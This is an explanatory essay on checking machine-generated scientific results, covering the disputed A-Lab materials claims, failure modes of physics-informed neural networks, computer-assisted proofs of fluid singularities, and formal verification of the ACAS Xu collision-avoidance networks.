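In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed 43 compounds claimed by the A-Lab team, including two that A-Lab had made only with human help. The A-Lab team had classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 successes.

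| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem involves disorder, which occurs in many crystals when two kinds of metal atom share the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, in which each kind of atom has its own positions. If chemists have made only the disordered version of a compound, the ordered version is missing from the ICSD and so looks like a new material.

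In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the claimed compounds, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in a repeating cube with sides of about 4.20 Å. With a common laboratory X-ray source of wavelength 1.54 Å, layers one cube side apart should give a peak where $\sin\theta = 1.54/(2 \times 4.20)$, so $2\theta$ is about 21.1°. If the metals are instead mixed at random, the layers halfway between these have the same average composition, and their reflections cancel the peak. The measured pattern has no peak at this angle.

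The A-Lab team had fitted this pattern with a disordered structure whose cubic unit cell had sides of 4.203 Å. The sides are 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide, and they shrink roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. A side of 4.203 Å therefore implies that about 26% of the metal atoms are nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The powder was evidently a mixed magnesium–nickel oxide of a kind chemists had studied for many years.

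Other diffraction patterns could not show whether a compound was ordered or disordered. Five of the claimed compounds were ordered versions of lead–antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical calculated patterns. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of ordering would be a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°. In such cases Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound as the simpler explanation. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of discovery, but it does not prove that the ordered compound was absent.

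Some of the fits were plainly wrong. The fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained, whereas Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds.

The critics accept that A-Lab made three of its 58 targets as predicted. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so none was new. The critics' fits have limits, since they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they published detailed alternative fits for only some of the compounds.

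### Why the energy calculation had the same blind spot

The theory check in this case was the calculated energy, which indicates whether a compound should be stable. The Materials Project calculates it for a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, the stable structure is the one with the lowest free energy, $H - TS$, where $H$ is approximately the calculated energy, $T$ is the temperature and $S$ is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. If a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel and the rest magnesium, placed at random, the entropy of mixing per metal atom is

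$$S = -k\,(0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75) \approx 0.56\,k,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this lowers the free energy by about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom when the oxygen is included. That is three times the 10 meV margin A-Lab used to choose targets, so an ordered crystal that looks stable at absolute zero may well be disordered when it forms.

The pattern that the network was trained to recognise also came from the same ordered structure. The calculated stability and the match with the measured pattern therefore both depended on a database that left out disorder, although they looked like two separate pieces of evidence for the target.

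A second check is more useful when its errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a model misidentifies 20 of 100 powders, and the check accepts all 80 correct answers. If the check catches 90% of the errors whatever their cause, 2 errors remain among 82 accepted powders, or 2.4%. But if 15 of the 20 errors come from disorder, which the check cannot detect, and it catches 90% of the other five, about 15.5 errors remain among 95.5 accepted powders, or 16%.

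A measurement that reveals one kind of error may not reveal another. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring which elements a new material contains. This would help with the claimed compound CaNi(PO₃)₄, whose diffraction pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound without calcium, but not with Mg₃NiO₄, whose ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutron diffraction can sometimes detect ordering that X-rays miss, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons.

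### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided more data to support the claims and agreed that a person could fit the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team removed one compound that it had mistakenly included in the training data and refitted the other 40 patterns by hand. It confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The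 corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%.

Much of the gap between 36 successes and three comes from how the two groups define the target material. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues reject this because ordering can change a material's magnetic and catalytic properties. The looser standard is fair for judging whether A-Lab's recipes work, but it does not test whether the atoms are arranged as predicted.

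The definition explains only part of the gap, since Leeman and colleagues also judged half of the original fits too poor to use. In the new analysis, the A-Lab team compared each target with other known compounds and reported that none of the 36 patterns could be fitted satisfactorily without the target. This is much stronger evidence than the automated fits, but it still doesn't support the claim of 41 discoveries.

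### Diffraction software in 2025 and 2026

*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes newer software, from some of the same researchers, that looks for competing explanations. It tries combinations of up to five known compounds, fits the promising ones to the whole pattern, and reports all those that fit about equally well. For one powder it found four explanations with an $R_{wp}$ between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main compounds but differed in the third, because every candidate for it had a strong peak near 36.5°, as did the measured pattern. The software leaves the choice to an expert or to a further measurement, such as one of the powder's composition.

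Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known ingredients. From eight-minute scans, Dara identified exactly the right compounds in all 20, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, did so in 18. On 20 powders from reactions in A-Lab, Dara accounted for every peak in 15, a human expert in 16 and Jade in 7. The comparison with the expert is weaker evidence, because the expert had seen Dara's suggestions and because accounting for every peak does not prove that the compounds are right. Dara cannot identify structures missing from its database, which is why it failed on a group of disordered battery materials.

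A laboratory that runs Dara can still discard the alternatives. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes one that keeps only the combination with the lowest $R_{wp}$. The laboratory's language-model agents can tell from the $R_{wp}$ when a fit is poor, but not when another combination fits equally well.

Other programs estimate a probability for each candidate compound. The system in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) does this and also lets scientists add or remove candidates during a run. Their knowledge matters because probabilities over a fixed list can add up to 1 even when the real compound is not on it.

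Uncertainty estimates based on calculated structures can also be too narrow for real samples. In *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to put 90% intervals around the predicted energies of identified structures. Intervals set using database structures contained the reference energy for only 55% of the measured samples in their development data and 81% in a held-out set. Excluding failed fits raised the development figure to 78%. Setting the intervals with 49 measured samples instead of database structures raised the held-out figure to 95%.

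Wang and colleagues check the energy and the fit separately. Of 127 held-out samples that completed the analysis, 113 passed the energy check, but only two had an $R_{wp}$ of 20% or less. A plausible energy is therefore weak evidence that the software has found the right structure. Their system can also recommend settings for a new scan, which a person carries out. For a silicon sample, the new scan reduced the $R_{wp}$ from 22.2% to 16.4%, enough to pass the fit check.

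In Cao and colleagues' system, a separate inspection program compares each candidate with the full measured pattern. If a candidate fails this inspection, agreement between two search methods cannot override the result. Without information about which elements were present, the system's first choice was right for 96% of simulated patterns, but for only 82% of patterns in one measured collection and 41% in another.

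Even a test on measured patterns depends on someone deciding which compound each sample contains. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) reports that a program called RADAR-PD found the reference compound in 232 of 291 measured patterns, compared with 187 for another program, Dara. The researchers selected the patterns partly by using a language model to help choose the labels and Rietveld refinement to confirm them. Patterns that are hard to fit were therefore less likely to be in the test, and a wrong label could have passed if its structure fit well.

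## Neural solvers of differential equations: when satisfying the equation guarantees the answer

A differential equation relates a quantity to its rates of change. A tester can check a proposed solution by putting it into the equation, without measuring anything. The difference between the two sides of the equation is called the residual, and it is zero everywhere for an exact solution. Computed solutions almost always leave a small residual. Whether a small residual means a small error depends on the equation, and for some equations mathematicians can prove that the error must also be small.

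### Training a network on the residual

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position $x$ and a time $t$ and outputs a value $u(x,t)$, such as a temperature. Its developer needs no examples of correct solutions. If the equation is $F(u) = 0$ and the starting and boundary conditions are $B(u) = 0$, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{w_F}{N_F}\sum_{i=1}^{N_F}\bigl|F(u)(x_i,t_i)\bigr|^2 + \frac{w_B}{N_B}\sum_{j=1}^{N_B}\bigl|B(u)(x_j,t_j)\bigr|^2.$$

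The first sum is over $N_F$ points inside the region and the second over $N_B$ points at its edges and at the starting time. The weights $w_F$ and $w_B$ set how much each sum counts.

For an equation that nobody has solved, the loss is often the only sign of how accurate the network's solution is, so a wrong solution with a low loss is a confident error.

### From the residual to the error

Take the equation $u' = \lambda u$ with $u(0) = 0$, whose only solution is $u = 0$. Suppose a network outputs a function $v$ with $v(0) = 0$ and a residual $r(t) = v'(t) - \lambda v(t)$ that is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in size. Since the true solution is zero, $v$ is itself the error. Multiplying the definition of $r$ by $e^{-\lambda t}$ gives

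$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{-\lambda t}v(t)\bigr) = e^{-\lambda t}r(t),$$

and integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

$$v(t) = \int_0^t e^{\lambda(t-s)}\,r(s)\,ds, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |v(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{\lambda}.$$

With a residual of at most 0.001, the error at time 1 can reach about 2.2 if $\lambda = 10$, but is at most about 0.0001 if $\lambda = -10$. A constant residual of 0.001 reaches the bound in both cases, so no smaller bound would hold. In the integral, the error caused by a residual at time $s$ is multiplied by $e^{\lambda(t-s)}$ by time $t$, so it grows if $\lambda$ is positive and fades if $\lambda$ is negative. To guarantee an error below 0.001 at time 1 with $\lambda = 10$, the residual would have to stay below about 0.00000045.

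The same bound holds for other solutions of this equation, because the difference between an approximate and an exact solution obeys the same formula. For a nonlinear equation, a mathematician has to find a limit on how fast nearby solutions can separate. That can be very hard, and a limit that is too high gives a useless bound.

### Networks that settle on a wrong solution

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on equations with known exact solutions. One describes a wave that moves around a ring of length $2\pi$ at speed $\beta$:

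$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x,0) = \sin x.$$

The solution, $\sin(x - \beta t)$, is the starting wave shifted by $\beta t$. The networks' average relative error was 75% at $\beta = 20$, 90% at $\beta = 30$ and 96% at $\beta = 40$.

The networks were large enough to represent the solution. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same design on slow waves first and raised the speed in stages, the errors fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, they trained the network on successive short time intervals, which cut the error from 93% to about 2% in one typical case.

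Along a path that moves with the wave, the error changes at a rate equal to the residual, so these failures were not due to the equation magnifying errors. If the residual is at most 0.001 everywhere and the starting and boundary conditions hold exactly, the error at time 1 is at most 0.001, whatever the wave's speed. A network with a large error must therefore fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

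A low loss does not rule this out. At $\beta = 30$ the wave travels almost five times around the ring by time 1, so a small mismatch where the ends of the ring meet can add to the error on every lap. The loss also measures the residual only at the chosen points. If these form a grid, a function could equal the exact solution up to one row of points, then drop smoothly to zero before the next row. Its loss would be zero, but it would be wrong at all later times.

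Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attributed failed training to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Researchers had previously thought that training got trapped in a poor solution, separated from the right one by a barrier of higher loss. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding made the training program stop too early, and all 2,000 random starts failed on the wave equation. When they switched a failed network to 64-bit numbers and continued training, the loss fell only slightly further but the error dropped steeply.

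Xu and colleagues describe the failures as cases of near-zero loss, but the loss was not always near zero. On the wave equation, their plain 32-bit network had a loss of 0.013 and an average error of 69%. On a reaction equation, the loss was 0.199 and the error was 98%, so the loss was some indication of the failure.

Later tests support only part of their explanation. In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026), 64-bit arithmetic lowered the error in every controlled comparison but fixed only one of five failed runs on a hard version of the wave equation. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) found that even 64-bit networks fail if they train on too few points, which is consistent with the example of the function that goes wrong between rows. On a standard set of failure cases, adding a penalty on gradients to 64-bit training cut errors to less than a tenth of those from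 the best earlier methods.

Training has also become faster. *PINNeval* (2026) compares combinations of network design, precision and training method on nine equations. On its wave problem, the median run took 111 minutes for a specialised 32-bit network and under 5 minutes for a plain 64-bit one with a newer training method. These remedies make failures rarer, but none bounds the error when the solution is unknown.

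### Testing a solver on a problem with a known answer

The earlier heated-plate test, which starts from a chosen solution and works back to its source, is called the method of manufactured solutions. For a program that solves $-u'' = f$ between 0 and 1, with $u = 0$ at both ends, a tester could choose $u = \sin(\pi x)$, which requires the source $f = \pi^2\sin(\pi x)$.

The most common grid method for this equation replaces $u''$ with a formula that uses three neighbouring grid points. Halving the grid spacing should, in theory, cut the error to about a quarter. The table gives the largest error at any grid point for a correct program and for one with a bug that makes the source 1% too strong.

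| Grid spacing | Correct program | Program with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.0083 | 0.0183 |
| 1/20 | 0.0021 | 0.0121 |
| 1/40 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

The bug is visible because the error levels off near 0.01 instead of falling by a factor of four with each grid refinement. On the coarsest grid alone, the error of 0.0183 could be mistaken for the normal inaccuracy of a coarse grid.

A tester can also train a PINN on a manufactured problem and measure its true error, but the error seldom falls at a predictable rate. It has three sources: the network may be too small to represent the solution, the training points too sparse, and training may stop before it finds the best parameters. A grid program can solve its equations almost exactly, which leaves only the error from the grid spacing. For a network, adding neurons or points reduces the first two sources but not necessarily the third, and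 a larger network can be harder to train. The result also varies with the random seed. If the error stops falling, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is a bug or incomplete training.

A manufactured problem may also be easier than the real one. Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend testing the code on idealised problems and then checking the accuracy of its solutions on realistic benchmarks.

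### Are learned solvers faster?

Many researchers use neural networks because they expect them to be faster than standard solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched the literature available by April 2023 and found 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver did better.

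They judged each of the 76 comparisons by two rules. The two solvers must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. The first rule matters because any standard solver can run faster on a coarser grid. For example, a solver might take 100 seconds on a fine grid and 1 second on a coarse one. A network that takes 2 seconds and is only as accurate as the coarse run is 50 times faster than the fine run but half as fast as the coarse run.

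Of the 76 comparisons, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two may have done so, and 14 appeared fair. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger standard methods, which beat the learned solver in seven. In the most cited article, the learned solver's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to 7. In the second most cited, a solver reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower.

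The ratings depend on two people's judgement, but they counted a rule as satisfied when unsure, so 60 may be too low. The review left out weather models, so it does not test the speed of those discussed earlier. It also left out PINNs, because standard methods were already known to be far faster at computing a solution from given starting and boundary conditions.

McGreivy and Hakim also used articles on PINNs to check whether researchers omit unfavourable results. Of the 76 articles claiming an advantage, 61 compared speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Of 60 randomly chosen PINN articles, whose writers presumably knew that their method was slower, five made such a comparison in the abstract and seven made one anywhere in the article. Some of those writers may have been interested in something other than speed, so the gap suggests bias but does not prove it.

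### Turning an approximate solution into a proof

With a good enough approximation, a mathematician can prove that an exact solution exists and say how far away it is. The square root of 2 is a simple example. The approximation 1.414 leaves a residual of $1.414^2 - 2 = -0.000604$. If the exact root is $1.414 + e$, then $(1.414 + e)^2 = 2$, which rearranges to

$$e = \frac{0.000604 - e^2}{2.828}.$$

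For any $e$ between −0.000214 and 0.000214, the right-hand side is also between those limits. It also changes much more slowly than $e$ does, so repeatedly applying the formula converges to a single value. This proves that exactly one root lies within 0.000214 of 1.414, and the proof doesn't require knowing the root.

The same argument works for many differential equations. It needs three numbers: a bound $\varepsilon$ on the residual, a bound $K$ on how much the equation magnifies small errors, and a bound $M$ on the effect of the squared error. If some distance $\rho$ satisfies

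$$K(\varepsilon + M\rho^2) \le \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2KM\rho < 1,$$

there is exactly one true solution within $\rho$ of the approximation. For the square root, $K$ is 1/2.828 and $M$ is 1. For the equation $u' = \lambda u$ up to time 1, $K$ would be about 2,200 if $\lambda = 10$ and 0.1 if $\lambda = -10$. A nonlinear equation with $K = 2{,}200$ and $M = 1$ would need a residual below about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is why such proofs often need extremely accurate approximations.

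All three bounds have to hold everywhere, despite the computer's rounding. Interval arithmetic ensures this by replacing each number with a range that certainly contains it and rounding the ends of the range outwards. To four decimal places, one third becomes the range from 0.3333 to 0.3334, and its square becomes 0.1110 to 0.1112.

An interval can also cover a whole stretch of space, including the gaps between test points. To bound $x(1-x)$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1, a program can multiply the range of $x$ by the range of $1-x$. This gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Dividing the range of $x$ into ten equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.3, and more pieces bring it closer to 0.25.

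Researchers have completed proofs of this kind. *Finite-time blow-up for the real-valued defocusing energy-supercritical NLW* (2026) proves that solutions of a nonlinear wave equation can become infinite for three combinations of dimension and strength of nonlinearity. The proof depends on a finite set of inequalities, which a computer verified in interval arithmetic.

### What the 2025 search for singularities computed

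A solution blows up, or forms a singularity, when it or its slope becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, the equation $u' = u^2$ with $u(0) = 1$ has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Mathematicians have long asked whether solutions to the equations of fluid motion can blow up when the flow starts out smooth.

A computer cannot follow a flow all the way to infinity. Researchers therefore often look for a self-similar solution, which keeps the same shape as it shrinks in size and grows in strength:

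$$\phi(x,t) = (1-t)^k\,\Phi(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+s}}.$$

The shape $\Phi$, called the profile, does not change with time and stays finite. The problem is then to find a profile and a scaling rate $s$ that satisfy a fixed equation, and a PINN can search for both.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used this method to find singularities that the slightest disturbance prevents. Ordinary simulations almost always miss these, because even a tiny numerical error pushes the flow away from the singularity. Mathematicians expect any singularities in fluids without walls to be of this kind. The table gives each solution's largest residual on a dense grid of test points, with solutions numbered by how many independent kinds of disturbance can prevent the singularity.

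| Equation | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF), a one-dimensional model | Stable and first unstable | about $10^{-13}$ |
| CCF | Second unstable | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Flow through porous material | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq equations with a wall | Stable and three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

The Boussinesq case is closely related to the Euler equations for frictionless, axially symmetric flow inside a cylinder. To reach this precision, Wang and colleagues built known properties of the solutions into their networks. They also kept the networks small enough to use a training method that requires too much computation for most networks but converged much faster here than the usual methods. For some solutions, they trained a second network to correct the first one's errors, which reduced the residuals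 for the first two CCF solutions by a factor of about 100,000.

None of these results is a theorem. Wang and colleagues computed the residuals at a finite set of points, counted the destabilising disturbances numerically, and fitted their formula for the scaling rates of further unstable solutions to the few they had found. They say that an accuracy of $10^{-13}$ is enough for a computer-assisted proof about the CCF model, but in 2025 that proof was still in preparation. They also cite McGreivy and Hakim's critical review and reply that they do not offer PINNs as general or faster solvers, only as a way to find previously unknown solutions. The reply is fair, since the review's objections concern speed.

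Most completed proofs use profiles from conventional methods. A PINN first found the profile for a stable singularity of the Euler equations with a wall, but its error of about $10^{-3}$ was too large for a proof. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that this singularity exists using a profile they had computed conventionally. A later paper, *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026), still describes neural networks as "another promising route" to such proofs.

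In *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues (2026) brought a neural profile for a fluid without walls closer to a proof. They replaced the network with splines, which are polynomials joined end to end and are easier to bound. They then used interval arithmetic to show that the residual is at most on the order of $10^{-3}$. This bound is much larger than $10^{-13}$, but it holds at every point instead of only on a grid.

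This rigorous bound gives $\varepsilon$ but not $K$. Duruisseaux and colleagues reduced the question of stability to a long but finite list of inequalities, and in September 2026 they had not yet certified the constants in them. If some of the inequalities fail, the profile may still be close to a true singularity, but this argument would not prove it.

### The Navier–Stokes problem in late 2026

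The Navier–Stokes equations add friction to the Euler equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that a flow can blow up when it starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the institute states the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI said its system had proved the two that amount to a disproof.

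Many mathematicians wanted to know what happens without a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the forced version less interesting and probably much easier.

OpenAI's proof comes with about 230,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written proof. This mismatch would not make the Lean theorem false. Whether the theorem means what people intended is also in dispute. Lean cannot check this, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

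On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, one of the researchers behind the 2025 search, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved this for the Euler equations without walls. They used AI heavily in both proofs. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy experts had expected to work. The strategy is to numerically construct an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

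The proof has a Lean part of about 600,000 lines and a numerical part. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the Lean part assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, and that a separate interval-arithmetic calculation has to confirm this. As of 21 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had published only a digital fingerprint of the profile and said they would release the profile itself soon. Until then, others could check the reasoning from the profile to the blow-up but could not repeat the calculation for the profile.

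The solution blows up, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so close to the singularity even an exact solution does not describe water or air.

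## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties for every input

Computer-assisted proofs about fluids rely on bounds that hold at every point. Software can compute similar bounds for a trained neural network and use them to prove that its outputs meet a requirement for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. Researchers developed many of these methods on one set of small networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another. By 2026 the best software could settle each standard question about these networks in under two minutes. But each of these questions concerns a single piece of advice, and a 2022 study found that a series of advice from the networks could steer an aircraft into a collision.

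### From a table of advice to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Once a second, it takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5° or 3° a second.

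The designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers of an early prototype therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five possible values of the previous advice and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. Each one passes the other five inputs through 300 ReLUs in six layers and outputs a score for each possible piece of advice. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. The advice comes with no indication of uncertainty, so any wrong advice is a confident error.

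Earlier safety assessments had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a finite number of simulations leaves some inputs untested.

### Turning a requirement into a search

One requirement is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To prove it, Katz and colleagues search for an exception. If $X$ is the region of inputs that describe such encounters and $s_k(x)$ is the score for advice $k$, the search is for an input $x$ with

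$$x \in X \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{clear}}(x) \le s_k(x) \ \text{ for every other } k.$$

If the solver finds such an input, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in $X$.

Apart from its ReLUs, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, and a standard method called simplex solves the resulting linear inequalities efficiently. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero, so 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

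A network with input $x$ and two units, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, shows how a solver can avoid checking every combination of active and inactive units. The network's output is $y = a + b$. Suppose $y$ must be at most 1 for every $x$ from −1 to 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, which only guarantees that $y$ is at most 2. The solver therefore splits on $a$. If $a$ is active, $x$ is between 0 and 1, so $b$ is 0 and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $a$ is inactive, $x$ is between −1 and 0 and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1. The proof covers infinitely many inputs with two cases instead of four. If the requirement were that $y$ is at most 0.9, the first case would produce a counterexample such as $x = 0.95$.

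Katz and colleagues use this network as an example and say that its output always equals its input. Under their equations, this is false for negative inputs. For example, $x = -1$ gives $y = 1$. The error does not affect their calculation, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1, but a solver would have found it.

The program Reluplex starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule for some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

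Reluplex checked the networks against ten requirements. The requirement about an intruder straight ahead held for all 42 networks to which it applied, and the proofs took 11 minutes each on average. For another requirement, Reluplex found an input after 11 hours on which a network disagreed with the original table. It ran out of time on one requirement, and on four of the 45 networks it checked for another.

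Reluplex found that 35 networks violated a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn. In that case, the requirement was badly chosen. But relaxing a requirement after a network fails it is only safe if there is an independent reason to think the behaviour is harmless.

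### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Suppose a network must advise a turn in every head-on encounter. If it alternates between left and right every second, each output meets the requirement, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. An open-loop proof covers only single outputs, so it cannot rule out this failure. A closed-loop proof also covers how the aircraft moves in response and what the system advises next.

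Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the advised turns start immediately. The aircraft's position $(x, y)$ and heading $\theta$ then follow

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = u,$$

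where $v$ is its speed and $u$ is the advised turn rate. A collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. Each encounter starts with them more than 18.5 km apart, outside the system's range.

Instead of following every possible encounter forwards, Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions.

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small cells by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were closing vertically.
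2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This step is exact, because the turn rate is fixed during that second.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on the rounded values, and discarded every state in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. They repeated this until no states were left, so that nothing could lead to that collision, or until the aircraft were out of range, so that a complete encounter could end in it.

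Rounding the inputs changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter with the original networks and used a finer grid if the aircraft no longer collided.

Within a minute, the search also found encounters in which an aircraft using the original networks collided with an intruder. In one, a fast intruder came into range and the network immediately advised a turn, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the network turned it back. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft a few seconds before the collision. This made the angle describing the intruder's direction jump from −180° to 180°, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision.

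A safety proof covers aircraft flying at about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises. It took 32 minutes, but it applies only to the system with rounded inputs. An aircraft could use the same rounding in flight, usually with a small loss of performance.

Random simulation would have found some of the collisions but probably not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same height, and another 100 for aircraft closing vertically. The same-height batches averaged 17 collisions each and the vertical batches 0.07, so a single vertical batch would most likely have contained none. In the simulated vertical collisions, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than about 380 km/h, whereas the backward search found a collision at 1,060 km/h.

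### Assumptions about motion and risk

Assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight makes the collisions stronger evidence of a flaw in the system, because sensor errors cannot have caused them. The same assumptions limit the proof, which does not cover an intruder that turns, a delayed response or a wrong measurement.

Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at top speed get about 730 m closer in that time, while the danger zone is only 300 m across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

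Designers of collision avoidance systems usually compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system, since no advice can save a slow aircraft from a faster one that chases it. By that standard, a system with a few rare failures can still be worth having. But the comparison can hide encounters like the second one, in which the advice causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original table had the same faults.

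### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not guarantee a correct proof. Some newer tools round their bounds safely, much as interval arithmetic does. However, the network on the aircraft also rounds its calculations, and its rounding may differ from that of the network in the proof.

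An annual competition has faced the same problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region, and it cannot overturn another tool's proof if it violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

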